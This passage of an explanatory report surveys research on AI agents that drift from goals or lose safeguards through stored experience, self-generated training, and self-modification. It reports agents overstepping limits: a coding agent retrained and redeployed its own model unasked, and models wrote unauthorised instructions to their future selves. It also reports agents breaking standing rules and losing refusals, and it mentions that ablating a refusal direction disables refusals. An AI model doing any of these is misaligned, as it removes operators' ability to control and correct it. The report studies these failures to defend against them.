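| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

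Several of these averages do not match the study's results for the individual texts. For example, averaging those results gives 32.5% for Grok 4's tool choices after reading and 10.4% for GPT-5's statements after reading.

All six models changed fewer of their stated opinions after research than after assigned reading. This does not show that letting an agent choose its own sources protects it. The research agents usually kept only short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, so they took in less of each text. The researchers also chose the subject for them.

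After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated opinions but 9.9% of its tool choices, so checking only its opinions would have shown almost no change.

Arguments from another model had a larger effect, though Geng and colleagues tested this with different questions, about moral dilemmas and safety. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after a debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts and data. An agent that learns by asking other agents, as OpenAI's agents did, may be easier to sway than one that only reads.

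### How much of the change was chance

Geng and colleagues did not measure how often the models would have changed their answers without reading anything. Language models often answer with some randomness, so if a model denies entry in 95% of runs, two independent runs will differ 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. That is close to the 9.9% change rate for GPT-5's tool choices after research, so chance could explain nearly all of those changes. The study's significance tests compare the change rates with zero, but random variation alone would produce a rate above zero. The researchers acknowledge that a fuller study would need more repeated runs.

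Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its tool choices after reading each text, whether the text was conservative or progressive. Choices that were unstable regardless of the reading would produce much the same pattern.

The changes in Grok 4's opinions are harder to attribute to chance. It changed 51% of its answers after reading Scruton, but 13.7% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. When asked for ratings from 0 to 100, it moved an average of 10 to 56 points away from its original position after the conservative texts, but about one point or less after the progressive ones. Random instability would have affected its ratings after both kinds of text. The models initially leaned progressive, so conservative texts had more room to change their answers.

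In a smaller test on ten topics, Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether it read the full texts, the texts without those sentences, or only those sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular information in it, but the test doesn't show which matters more. The results do suggest that deleting the most relevant passages would not reliably prevent a change of opinion.

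### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent that researches a drug to answer the nurse's question pursues a subgoal, such as a thorough literature review, and then has to return to the question. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents can do this. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund whose main goal was to hold companies with low emissions. The researchers instructed them to pursue profit first, then switch to the main goal once the fund reached a certain value.

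The drift score for purchases compares an undisturbed run with a test run. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the first and 60% in the second, its score is 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score stayed at zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at buying suitable ones.

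The length of the history did not explain most of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, most of the drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the scores rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If so, an agent that has already searched for a hundred steps may be less likely to stop searching, because its history contains a hundred examples of it.

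Outside pressure can also cause drift. In another test, the agents were given a single goal throughout, but received emails and news reports that favoured the opposite goal without ordering them to change. Agents told to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful instruction, which called profit their "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably. But some other models continued the drift when they took over a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal. In a harder test, with 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal in the inherited history,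 only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. The newcomers on the OpenAI agents' message board, which worked from other agents' notes, may have faced a similar risk.

An agent can get a low drift score by following harmful instructions. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agents received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models kept to their instructions and so got low drift scores.

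Ordinary material that an agent reads for its work can also make it less obedient. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 tasks in a row. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, but comments in the code contained arguments for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run.

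Unlike the study of political opinions, this one included runs without the pressure. In those runs, GPT-5 mini never broke a rule that favoured data quality over privacy, but it broke the rule almost every time when comments argued for privacy. It rarely broke rules that protected privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1, however, did drift from a privacy rule under pressure.

### Telling learning from drift

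Some of those comments gave the agents good reason to doubt the rule. According to one, auditors had found personal data in the company's output, and programmers had to anonymise all user data from then on. If that was true, the rule was out of date. But anyone with permission to edit the code could have written the comment. It was evidence that the company's wishes might have changed, so the agent should have asked someone with authority over the rule.

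*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes legitimate revision, caused by new evidence, from drift, caused by a model's repeated nudging. The paper is about people whose opinions change as they talk to a chatbot, but the distinction is also useful for agents. Among the seven older models tested, those that resisted drift tended to miss legitimate changes of mind, so making an agent more stubborn would also make it a worse learner.

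*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a check for research agents. Its example is an agent that starts by studying the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and gradually drifts into testing prompts. The agent would keep a record of its original question, its hypotheses, and the evidence for and against them. If its current question differed too much from the original, a second check would determine why. A change would be legitimate if the evidence showed that the original question was badly posed, but not if the new question merely suited the searches under way.

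An operator could directly test what caused the agent's new conclusion by giving a fresh copy of the model only the original goal and the evidence the agent cites. The pharmacy agent's finding about doses should pass this test, but an opinion that came from the general tone of a book probably would not. But a fresh copy has the same built-in biases, so its agreement doesn't prove the conclusion is right.

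Another check is to vary the order in which an agent reads its sources. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion from two texts whichever it reads first, so an agent that always ends up agreeing with the last book it read is not weighing the evidence.

Changes in goals need authorization as well as good evidence. Suppose the pharmacy agent finds excellent evidence that untreated migraine does more harm than the hospital assumed. That may be a good reason for the hospital to accept more risk from drug combinations, but the decision belongs to the hospital. The agent should report the evidence and keep its present goal until someone with authority changes it.

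### Reminders, fresh contexts and repeated tests

An agent can stop following an instruction because the text containing it is no longer in its context. Research produces a lot of text, and many agent systems make room by replacing older material with a short summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with standing rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context in full. After a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases. Restoring the exact wording after each summary brought this back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Summaries had the most effect on rules specific to one organisation, since training had already taught the models some general safety norms. A hospital's limit on which sources an agent may use could be lost in this way.

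Reminders help less when the agent can already see its goal. Arike and colleagues used the more forceful instruction in all their goal-switching tests, and most of the agents still drifted. Restating a goal also doesn't clarify it. The pharmacy agent would not learn how much risk the hospital accepts from seeing the word "dangerous" again.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch for drift and steer the system back, without retraining the models that do the work. This agent would need its own reliable statement of the goal, because without one it could adopt the drift from the history it reads.

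Restarting an agent with a fresh context removes the accumulated text and the pattern of past actions. It also removes what the agent has learned, so operators may let it keep its memory, which can preserve the drift. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The model's instructions first described it as careful, then as quick and decisive, and it stored memories while following the second description. A judge model's score for the decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the first description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. The experiment used just five test tasks, but it shows why restoring the instructions may not be enough. Stored experience can also weaken an agent's refusals, as the next section explains.

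Repeated tests can catch changes that these measures miss. GPT-5 mini would have passed a test of the security rule on its first task and failed one on its ninth, so operators need to test agents both before and after long periods of work. The tests should cover what agents do as well as what they say, because several of the agents Menon and colleagues studied could identify the right goal but did not fully act on it.

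Every month, the hospital could test its working agent and a fresh copy on the same set of invented patients, running each several times. If two runs of the fresh copy differed on 9% of the patients, a 10% difference between the copy and the working agent would be little evidence that the working agent had drifted. Where the two consistently disagreed, a pharmacist could check whether new evidence justified the working agent's advice. The hospital would need to replace some of the patients regularly, because an agent with a memory might recognise them.

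## Agents that learn from their own experience and lose safeguards

Most of the drift in the last section came from text in an agent's context, which an operator can clear by restarting the agent. But a self-evolving agent stores what it has learned and uses it in later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "misevolution" for cases in which this learning causes harm that nobody intended. Misevolution can happen without an attacker, and without anyone training the model on harmful examples.

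### The update rule

Shao and colleagues describe an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), where M is the model with its weights, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow. The workflow is the order of steps in which one or more models handle a task. After each task, the agent updates itself by the rule of Gao and colleagues from the background section, using the record of its work, τ, and the feedback, r:

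θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers choose f to maximise the total of u(τ, r) over many tasks, where u usually measures how well the agent performed. An agent seldom scores higher for refusing a harmful request or checking a file before opening it, so the rule does nothing to preserve these habits.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that a lesson can be harmless when the agent learns it and become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely. The pharmacy agent might correctly learn that it does not need to call the pharmacist about paracetamol. If it stores this as "routine painkillers need no call", it may later skip a call about a drug that needs one.

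### Stored strategies and unasked refunds

SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through a set of real software bugs three times. They then gave it 160 requests to write malware. The agent refused 99.4% of them without its stored strategies and 54.4% with them, although the strategies came from fixing bugs and the weights had not changed. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases with stored strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced what the judge counted as a successful attack.

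An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. None of the models acted unsafely without the history, but models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in more than 60% of cases when they had it. They repeated actions that had earned good ratings when the new situation called for a different one. In one medical case, the agent told a gunshot victim to stay calm and breathe deeply.

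The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the results do not show how often ordinary work would produce them. They also let a history build up by itself over 100 rounds of simulated customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. An agent with this habit may offer refunds to customers who never asked for one.

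Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, measured how much biased feedback adds to the problem. They gave nine models memories that mixed correct notes with misleading ones, such as stories about coffee curing headaches. Each model answered three rounds of related questions and stored its answers. In some runs, a simulated user praised shortcuts and criticised caution. On average across the models and both kinds of task, the share of unsafe responses rose from 76% to 80% without this feedback and from 75% to 88% with it. Some models also did worse on the later questions without any memory, so the difference between the two increases is the best measure of the feedback's effect.

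In the same study, memory was not always the cause of the unsafe behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice on 67% of the first-round questions with the contaminated memory and 27% without any. But in tasks that involved using tools, such as sending messages or sharing files, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 77% of first-round cases with memory and 78% without.

### Experience from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe when all its experience comes from harmless tasks. They tested two designs that store experience without changing the model's weights. Agent Workflow Memory extracts procedures from a fixed set of past tasks, while ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as the agent works. The agents learned from harmless web tasks or simulated household chores, and then received harmful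 requests. At each step they could read three stored items.

With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's increase of six tasks could be chance, but it is hard to explain an increase in all 21 comparisons by chance.

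With ReasoningBank, the rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. This is good evidence that the agent does not recover by itself, but only weak evidence that the danger keeps growing.

The stored lessons look like sensible advice. In one example, a household agent's lessons were to focus on the main goal, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about a few unnecessary steps. These lessons were in its context when it received a request to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. None of them covered tasks that should not be done.

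### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes its own tools can carry a flaw from a safe task into a dangerous one. In one of 25 test cases by Shao and colleagues, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could save its program as a tool. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach the computer's password file. Across eight models, the second task in these cases ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, calls the underlying problem self-referential trust, because the agent that made the tool also decides whether it is safe. An agent that did not think of the malicious path when writing the tool may miss it again when testing.

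Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Researchers made 371 samples by hiding harmful code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. These samples were made for the experiment, unlike the malicious skills on ClawHub. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of them, and GPT-4o refused one.

Changing the workflow can weaken an agent's safeguards even if each model in it behaves as before. The AFlow system tries different workflows and keeps those that solve more programming problems. After 20 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B, the best workflow generated three answers and combined them in a final step. On the same malware requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step favored more detailed answers, and more detail tends to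 make an answer to a malware request more harmful.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step always chooses an answer over a refusal when one is available. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck.

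### Training on tasks the model sets itself

In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems and solves them, and a computer checks its answers. The model is rewarded for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, and a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on tasks from a similar method, AgentGen. All five gave fewer safe responses after the training. When the researchers reran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually, even though it had not generated any openly harmful training data. Two of the four Absolute Zero models started from base models, which usually have little training in refusing requests, so their results are weaker evidence of how a well-protected model would change.

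SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, trains by finding tasks it recently failed and setting itself new, increasingly difficult ones. Before this training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out those instructions and clicked on the phishing links. Its safety declined in most of the risk categories that Shao and colleagues tested. People had set up the training in all these cases, whereas the next section describes an agent that started retraining its model unprompted.

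### Why safeguards weaken

One explanation is that agents imitate whatever succeeded before. This fits the refund agent best, because its behaviour changed soon after a single rewarded refund. It also fits the larger increase in unsafe responses when simulated users praised shortcuts. It is less convincing for the household agent, whose lessons contained no advice resembling the harmful requests.

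Zhao and colleagues argue that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to complete its next task because nearly all of its stored examples show it completing one. Another possible explanation is that any long prompt weakens the effect of a model's safety training. To test this, the researchers removed the stored lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART with ReasoningBank.

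| Model | No stored lessons | With stored lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. Agents that read more lessons at a time were also less safe. If the habit of carrying on causes the increase, examples of refusing should reduce it. When Zhao and colleagues added lessons from 50 harmful tasks that the agent had refused, attack success did rise much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, so it had partly replaced the habit of carrying on with a habit of refusing.

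Some of the increase comes from greater skill. Annotators examined cases in which stored lessons had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. They judged that the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's answer in 18% to 39% of these cases in the household test, depending on the model, and in at most 17% on BrowserART. In these cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task by accident, and the corrected format let it succeed.

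Forgetting can't explain the failures caused by memory or workflow, because the weights stay the same and the model behaves as before once the operator removes the memory or workflow. Forgetting could plausibly explain why SEAgent lost the ability to refuse and to avoid phishing sites, but training that rewards only finished tasks could also teach a model to continue when it should stop. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one copy of the model on SEAgent's tasks and another on the same tasks plus some requests that it is rewarded for refusing. If the second copy also became worse at spotting dangers that neither copy had practised, that would point to forgetting.

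Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is shallow, so almost any later change can weaken it. None of their experiments tests this directly.

### Results on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Ten of them acted unsafely in 62.5% to 80% of the 40 cases when given a misleading history of ratings, up from 10% to 20% without it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never acted unsafely. With the misleading history, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten finance cases.

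That result is striking because Claude Sonnet 4 did badly in the 2025 version of the test. But newer models can still have the problem. GPT-5 had the lowest unsafe rate in 2025, yet its successor, GPT-5.2, reached 62.5%. A model that resists one route to misevolution can also remain exposed to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 86% of the malicious GitHub projects, and harmless experience made it less safe in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

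The two versions of the memory test also differ in ways that make their results hard to compare. Without a history, no model acted unsafely in 2025, but ten of the newer models did so in 40% to 80% of the sales cases.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in this research only as judges of other agents' updates, so these experiments don't show how either would change with its own experience. The cause is likely to persist as long as designers select updates only for performance, but researchers have to measure the size of its effect again for each model.

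Liu and colleagues also found a case in which self-modification did no harm. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could edit the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that used hidden instructions. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, and by smaller amounts for the others. The agents had read a lot about security, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about staying safe, and this evidently affected what they learned.

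### Warnings in the prompt

Most of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tested added a sentence or two to the agent's instructions. To address problems with memory, for example, they told the agent to treat stored experience as a reference and decide for itself. To address problems caused by changes to the model's weights, they instead gave the model a short round of safety training.

| What the agent had changed | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
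|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Malware requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (misleading ratings) | Unsafe actions | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Malicious projects refused | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Attack success rate | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The warning about tools had by far the largest effect. The model evidently could recognise much of the harmful code but had not looked for it, like the search agents that relied on pages they could have identified as suspect. Even with the warning, it accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The other remedies did not restore the agents to their original safety level.

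Liu and colleagues found that a warning's effect depends heavily on the model. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four kinds of work in the memory test.

| Model | Unsafe with misleading ratings | After a warning | Malicious projects accepted | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
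| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-max | 72.5% | 70.0% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The warning removed all of GPT-5.2's unsafe actions in sales but none in customer service, a difference the model's average doesn't show. An operator who tested the warning only in sales would have thought it solved the problem.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, letting agents correct their memory worked better than warning them with a safety prompt. On the advice questions, agents could search the web to check a note and then rewrite it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate of unsafe advice fell from 67% to 46% with the safety prompt and to 19% with the correction tools. But with biased feedback, the rate with the tools rose to 30% by the third round, and most models became worse at spotting misleading notes over the rounds. The method also relies on the agent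 teaching itself to fix what it taught itself earlier, so it is only as reliable as the sources the agent finds.

### Deleting a bad lesson afterwards

An operator who finds a harmful note can delete it, but the agent may already have used it to write others. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in an agent that wrote itself short skills while solving command-line tasks. The agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains as flawed skills accumulated. When the researchers removed the skills they had identified as the cause, the agent regained only 17% of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited the same faulty reasoning.

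This experiment measured how many tasks the agent solved, so it does not show that lost refusals are equally hard to restore. Chen and colleagues found little research on that question. They point out that one successful attempt is enough to demonstrate an attack, while proving that a repair worked requires checking every place where the bad lesson might still have an effect.

Complete removal would require a record of which skills the agent had in its context when it wrote each new one. Existing skill libraries don't keep such records, according to Shang and colleagues. Even with these records, deleting everything the agent wrote while relying on a bad skill would remove some good skills too.

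### Checking an update before it takes effect

Shang and colleagues concluded that an agent should not be able to use a new skill until the skill passes an update gate. Their gate checks the skill's format, compares the agent's results with and without the skill on separate tasks, and uses a language model to look for invented facts or unsafe advice. It then tests the surviving skills together, because two skills that are harmless alone can give conflicting advice. With the gate, the agent kept improving over all five rounds and ended 10 percentage points above the best result without the gate, using about a fifth as many skills. The largest test set had 50 tasks, so that lead is five tasks at most.

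A gate that looks only at results can miss a harmful update. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, give the example of a simulated agent that has to walk past a conveyor belt without disturbing the sushi on it. Four possible updates all earned 50 points in five steps, but two of them knocked the sushi about. If the gate sees only points and steps, it has to accept all four or reject all four, whatever threshold its designers choose. Their method adds a comparison:

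1. It looks for an alternative update that gets exactly the same results as the proposed one but leads to visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both from the same starting state.
3. A language model judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative, and does so twice, with the order reversed the second time.
4. The agent keeps the update only if the judge finds it acceptable and it passes some fixed checks. If there is no suitable alternative, or the two judgments disagree, the agent stays as it was.

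Duan and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds, starting from 464 programs that each went through ten rounds of updates. Safety got worse at some point in 30.39% of runs with the ordinary gate and in 0.43% (two runs) with the comparison. The agents still kept about 90% of the available safe updates. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the comparison added almost nothing in these worlds, because the model already identified nearly all the harmful updates when judging them one at a time.

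The benefit was much smaller in simulated customer-service conversations, where the updates were written notes. The agent broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 under the ordinary gate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing two updates also shows only which one is safer, and both may be harmful.

The method has to run the same situation twice from the same point. The hospital can't do that with real patients, but it could test each proposed note on invented ones, as in the monthly tests for drift. Some of those cases should involve a drug combination the agent ought to refuse. An agent that had learned always to carry on would still get the ordinary cases right, so a gate that tested only those would let that lesson through.

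## A coding agent that retrained its own model

People set up the training that removed safeguards from some of the models in the last section. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that started the training itself. Irregular, an AI security company, had asked the agent to fix an application that gave wrong answers. It retrained the model behind the application and put the new version into service. The agent itself also ran on that model, so every later instance of the agent changed too.

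### One model in two roles

The model had open weights, which means that an organisation can download it, run it on its own computers and alter it. Irregular used one instance as the coding agent and another inside the application, and both loaded the same stored copy of the weights. The application translated ordinary English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For a request to add a column equal to the rating minus 1.09, the correct translation was:

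`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application began with a score of 0% on test queries that Irregular had kept back.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent traced the fault to the model, fine-tuned it and replaced the deployed version with the fine-tuned one.

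The agent's diagnosis was reasonable, since the model did not know kelp. It could have put the rules of kelp into the application's instructions, which the model would read with every request. Instead, it trained the model, which fixed the translations but also changed the agent that would do the next maintenance job, whatever that job was. The agent could have done all this without wanting to change itself.

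### What made retraining more likely

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's executive summary gives no percentages for these effects, so it shows that agents can retrain their own models but not how often they would.

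Other work suggests that self-modification is still difficult for many models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with Hyperagents, a system in which an agent rewrites its own instructions. Three large open-weights models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes. This difficulty is weak protection because it disappears as models improve.

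The agent could retrain its model because Irregular's setup gave it the weights, the tools to train them and a way to deploy the result. An agent that uses a model through another company's service normally cannot overwrite that model. Irregular points out that more organisations now run open-weights models themselves, to save money, protect their data or keep control, and that some reuse one capable model for several jobs. But an organisation can run its own model without giving a maintenance agent permission to replace it, and it is unclear how many grant that permission.

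Providing a clear fix for the application is an easy precaution. An agent that has a manual for kelp and an obvious place to put it has less reason to retrain anything.

### Private data and a lost refusal

An agent that chooses its own training data may include information it should never train on. Irregular showed that the updated model could learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source.

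Suppose the hospital's maintenance agent trains the model on a year of pharmacy requests, which contain patients' names and prescriptions, so that the model can better interpret nurses' questions. The pharmacy's database checks who is asking before it shows a record, but a model that has memorised the record can reproduce it without that check. If the hospital's public chatbot runs on the same model, a stranger might obtain a patient's prescriptions by typing the first few words of a request.

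Irregular also showed that an agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. This fits the decline in safety that Shao and colleagues found in models that generated their own training tasks.

Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model, so a team that had never heard of kelp could find that its chatbot had stopped refusing certain requests, with nothing in the chatbot's code to explain why. Irregular's demonstrations don't show how likely either side effect is in an ordinary repair.

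### SEAL: writing its own training material

Irregular's agent improvised its training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a method, SEAL, for a model to update its weights deliberately. With a new drug label, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model reads the label and writes a "self-edit". This can restate the label in forms that are easier to learn from, such as a list of its consequences, and can also choose settings for the training.
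2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit changes the model's weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the label without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the original model for self-edits that led to better answers, so it gradually learns to write more useful training material.

The last step happens while researchers are preparing the model. Afterwards, the model can write self-edits for new material.

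Like the updates in the last section, SEAL's self-edits are rewarded for task performance. So to catch an edit that weakens the model's refusals, developers would have to add a safety test to the reward or run one separately.

### Self-rewriting: changing the numbers directly

In November 2026, two groups reported that language models could improve a model by editing its weights, without training it. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes the earlier result, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues. They asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Sean Goedecke, one of the critics Willison cites, objected that Astra had followed the same steps as a human researcher. This is a fair reason not to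 call the skill superhuman, but an agent with ordinary research skill can still change a model without permission.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave each model its graded answers to practice math problems. The software blocked all ordinary training, but the model could run code to read and change its own weights, answer problems with and without the change, and inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

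In one session, Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters (weights), saw that 80.5% of its answers had reached the length limit before it finished. Of the answers it did finish, 96% were correct. It compared its hidden states in the two groups and found a direction, u, along which they differed. It then edited two matrices (tables of weights) in an early layer by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW.

This removes 5% of the matrix W's contribution along u and leaves its contributions in unrelated directions unchanged. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

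Fan and colleagues then added a check. The software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems hidden from the model, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to a parameter that helps control how quickly layers of a certain type discard earlier text, and it did so in every layer of that type. Fewer answers then ran out of space, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematical ability.

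The smaller models in the same family did much worse.

| Model | What it did to its weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Made no edit | – | – |
| 4 billion | Added random noise, later withdrew it | 44.1% | 0% |
| 9 billion | Added random noise and submitted the result | 47.5% | 0% |
| 27 billion, best of eight sessions | Raised one parameter in many layers | 57.2% | 63.8% |

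The figures for the 4-billion-parameter model come from its own tests during the session. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not show that it was losing the ability to solve the others.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is thin, because the comparison uses one session for each smaller model. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit when it had the same length limit as the smaller models. It succeeded after the researchers gave it a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

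They also report that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three edits submitted in random order would still run from worst to best one time in six. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys the wider field and finds that systems can keep useful changes, but that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

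The main results on self-rewriting measure accuracy on mathematics and image problems, not refusals or other safety behaviour. Refusals are worth testing because of a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They reported that refusal in the language models they studied depended on a single direction in the hidden states, and that removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Several of the 27-billion-parameter model's edits use the same kind of operation. A model that weakened a direction to finish its answers sooner could also weaken its refusals, if that direction overlapped with the refusal direction.

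### Why weights are harder to check than notes

*OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, in one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which models had written unauthorised instructions for later stages of their own work. OpenAI could count them because they were text that a person could read. If the same tendency had been in the weights, comparing the old and new versions would have shown only which numbers had changed.

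Self-rewriting is partly an exception. Fan and colleagues point out that each edit is a short program that can be read, compared and "taken back like a commit", a saved change to software that programmers can reverse. This is an advantage over fine-tuning. But a pharmacist who reads the program that added 0.5 to a parameter in dozens of layers can't tell from it what advice the model will give. If those layers now forget earlier text sooner, the model might also lose track of a source limit stated at the start of a long task. That is speculation, but a test made up of mathematics problems would not show whether it happens.

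With fine-tuning, an operator can at least read the training examples beforehand. This would catch patient names, but probably not examples that could weaken the model's refusals, since the self-training that made models less safe in the study by Shao and colleagues used no openly harmful data.

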